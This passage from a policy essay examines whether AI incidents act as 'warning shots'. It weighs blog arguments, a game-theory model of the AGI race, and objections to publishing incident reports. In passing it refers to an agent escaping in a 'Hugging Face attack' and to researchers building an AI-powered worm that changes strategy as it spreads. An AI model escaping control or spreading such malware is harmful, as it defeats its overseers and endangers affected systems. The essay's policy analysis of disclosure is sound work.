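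These events show that a harmless incident can attract political attention if people learn of it quickly and can tell who was responsible. It is less certain that such an incident can also change policy. The accord and the guidance deal with how companies control, test and monitor their agents, but don't limit what anyone may build. NORAD's repairs similarly dealt with message formats. This fits the nuclear pattern, in which large changes needed willing officials as well as publicity. But only five months have passed since the attack, and Birkland looked for an event's effects over two years.

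### The debate on warning shots

People who write about AI risk often use "warning shot" for an event that does limited harm and alerts the world to a greater danger. The term overlaps with "focusing event", but a focusing event need not point to anything worse. Much of the debate takes place in blog posts by people already worried about AI, who argue from a few historical examples, so it offers more hypotheses than evidence.

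One hope is that governments respond to failures more readily than to forecasts. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a visible failure spares politicians from having to act on "a potential future scenario". *Warning shots*, on the same forum, gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Sputnik changed American policy by leading the United States to spend more on rockets and science. An AI incident could similarly persuade a government to build AI faster.

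A post in the newsletter The Real AI, also called *Warning shots*, argues that politicians can be moved to act on AI without a disaster. In other fields they could often wait for one at little risk to themselves, but the post argues that advanced AI threatens their own lives, so they should treat it like a possible war once they understand it. It correctly notes that governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but the governments that understood this first went on to build tens of thousands of them. One reader replied that most people change their beliefs only when something visceral happens, though it could be a convincing story instead of a real disaster. *WarGames* lends that reply some support.

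*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much more pessimistic. It lists eight conditions for a warning shot to produce an effective response and says that likely events will probably not meet them all. The post does not assess the Hugging Face attack, but its conditions are easy to apply to it.

| Condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| It is likely to happen | It happened |
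| It comes early enough to act on | Probably |
| It makes a strong impression | On politicians and specialists, but there was little for others to see |
| It is sudden | Yes |
| It is unexpected | For most people, though two employees had raised concerns |
| People see AI as the cause | Yes, though some put more blame on managers |
| It turns people against further AI development | Some people |
| A response is ready | Several bills, none with enough support |

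The post supports an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development, and counts a response as weak if it makes society more resilient without restraining AI. By a similarly demanding standard, the 1963 hotline would also count as weak, because it made a nuclear crisis easier to manage but did not remove any missiles.

A more formal argument comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper about a race to build artificial general intelligence. In simplified form, suppose that winning the race is worth *W* to a developer and losing is worth *S*, that a disaster would cost everyone *D*, and that its probability is *p* whoever wins. Then:

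- The leader expects *W* − *pD*.
- The follower expects *S* − *pD*.
- The advantage of leading is *W* − *S*.

The harm from a disaster, *D*, cancels out, so a warning shot that convinces both developers that *D* is larger than they thought gives neither a new reason to slow down. If each also believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, a higher *D* makes winning more urgent. The paper concludes that a warning shot matters only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as legal liability.

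Johnson's argument about China follows the same logic. But the model assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that rivals can't agree to slow down together. Kennedy and Khrushchev did reach agreements after the Cuban missile crisis, although both countries kept building missiles.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster is a warning only to people who already have some idea of what it means. The nuclear record directly supports this, since Jones and Bickelman drew opposite lessons from the same bomb.

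### The case against wider disclosure

The oldest objection to disclosure is security. An account of how an agent escaped can show attackers which flaws to use. That justifies withholding some details until engineers have fixed the flaw, or giving them only to officials. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt and Brass want companies to report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. These audiences need not all receive the same version. After Goldsboro, the Air Force could have disclosed, without revealing the bomb's wiring, that only one switch had prevented a detonation.

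A detailed incident report might also teach a careless competitor or a criminal how to build agents that behave the same way. Nuclear history offers little guidance on this risk, because hardly anyone who read about Goldsboro could have built a hydrogen bomb. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads, so some of the danger already lies outside the leading companies. Matias and Zhang take this as a reason to extend independent incident reporting to open models and agents, though it also means that more people could use the details in a published report.

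The industry mainly objects that broad rules would produce too many reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face attack, argues that too many minor reports would hide the serious ones and that short deadlines lead to unreliable accounts. It would have companies share most near-misses voluntarily, which they might do less if sharing exposed them to penalties. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, but their concern about haste is reasonable, since Anthropic had to correct its July account in September.

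Still, companies can't use a voluntary channel to report incidents they haven't noticed, and several looked properly only after a competitor's public disclosure. OpenAI's experience in Australia also supports reporting early. The company apologised for waiting until its investigation was complete and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

AI companies could deal with the volume of near-misses as the Hart-Goldwater report did. It gave only totals for the thousands of lesser conferences and described the four most serious events. GovAI wants reporting of near-misses to be mandatory but would require independent investigations only for the serious ones.

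Fear of lawsuits is harder to address. Hoefer notes that the most useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. NASA's aviation system offers a precedent, but it mainly protects individuals who admit to unintentional mistakes. It would be harder to justify protecting a company whose executives had ignored a warning from their own staff.

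The last objection is that people will stop paying attention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls this "frog boiling": each incident is only slightly worse than the last, and society gets used to them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening with AI. Kristin O'Donovan found in her research on other disasters that experience builds up over several events, which suggests the opposite. Official interest in AI incidents also grew between July and October 2026 as more of them became public. But that was only a few months, and a long run of incidents in which nobody gets hurt could still convince people that future ones won't hurt anyone either.
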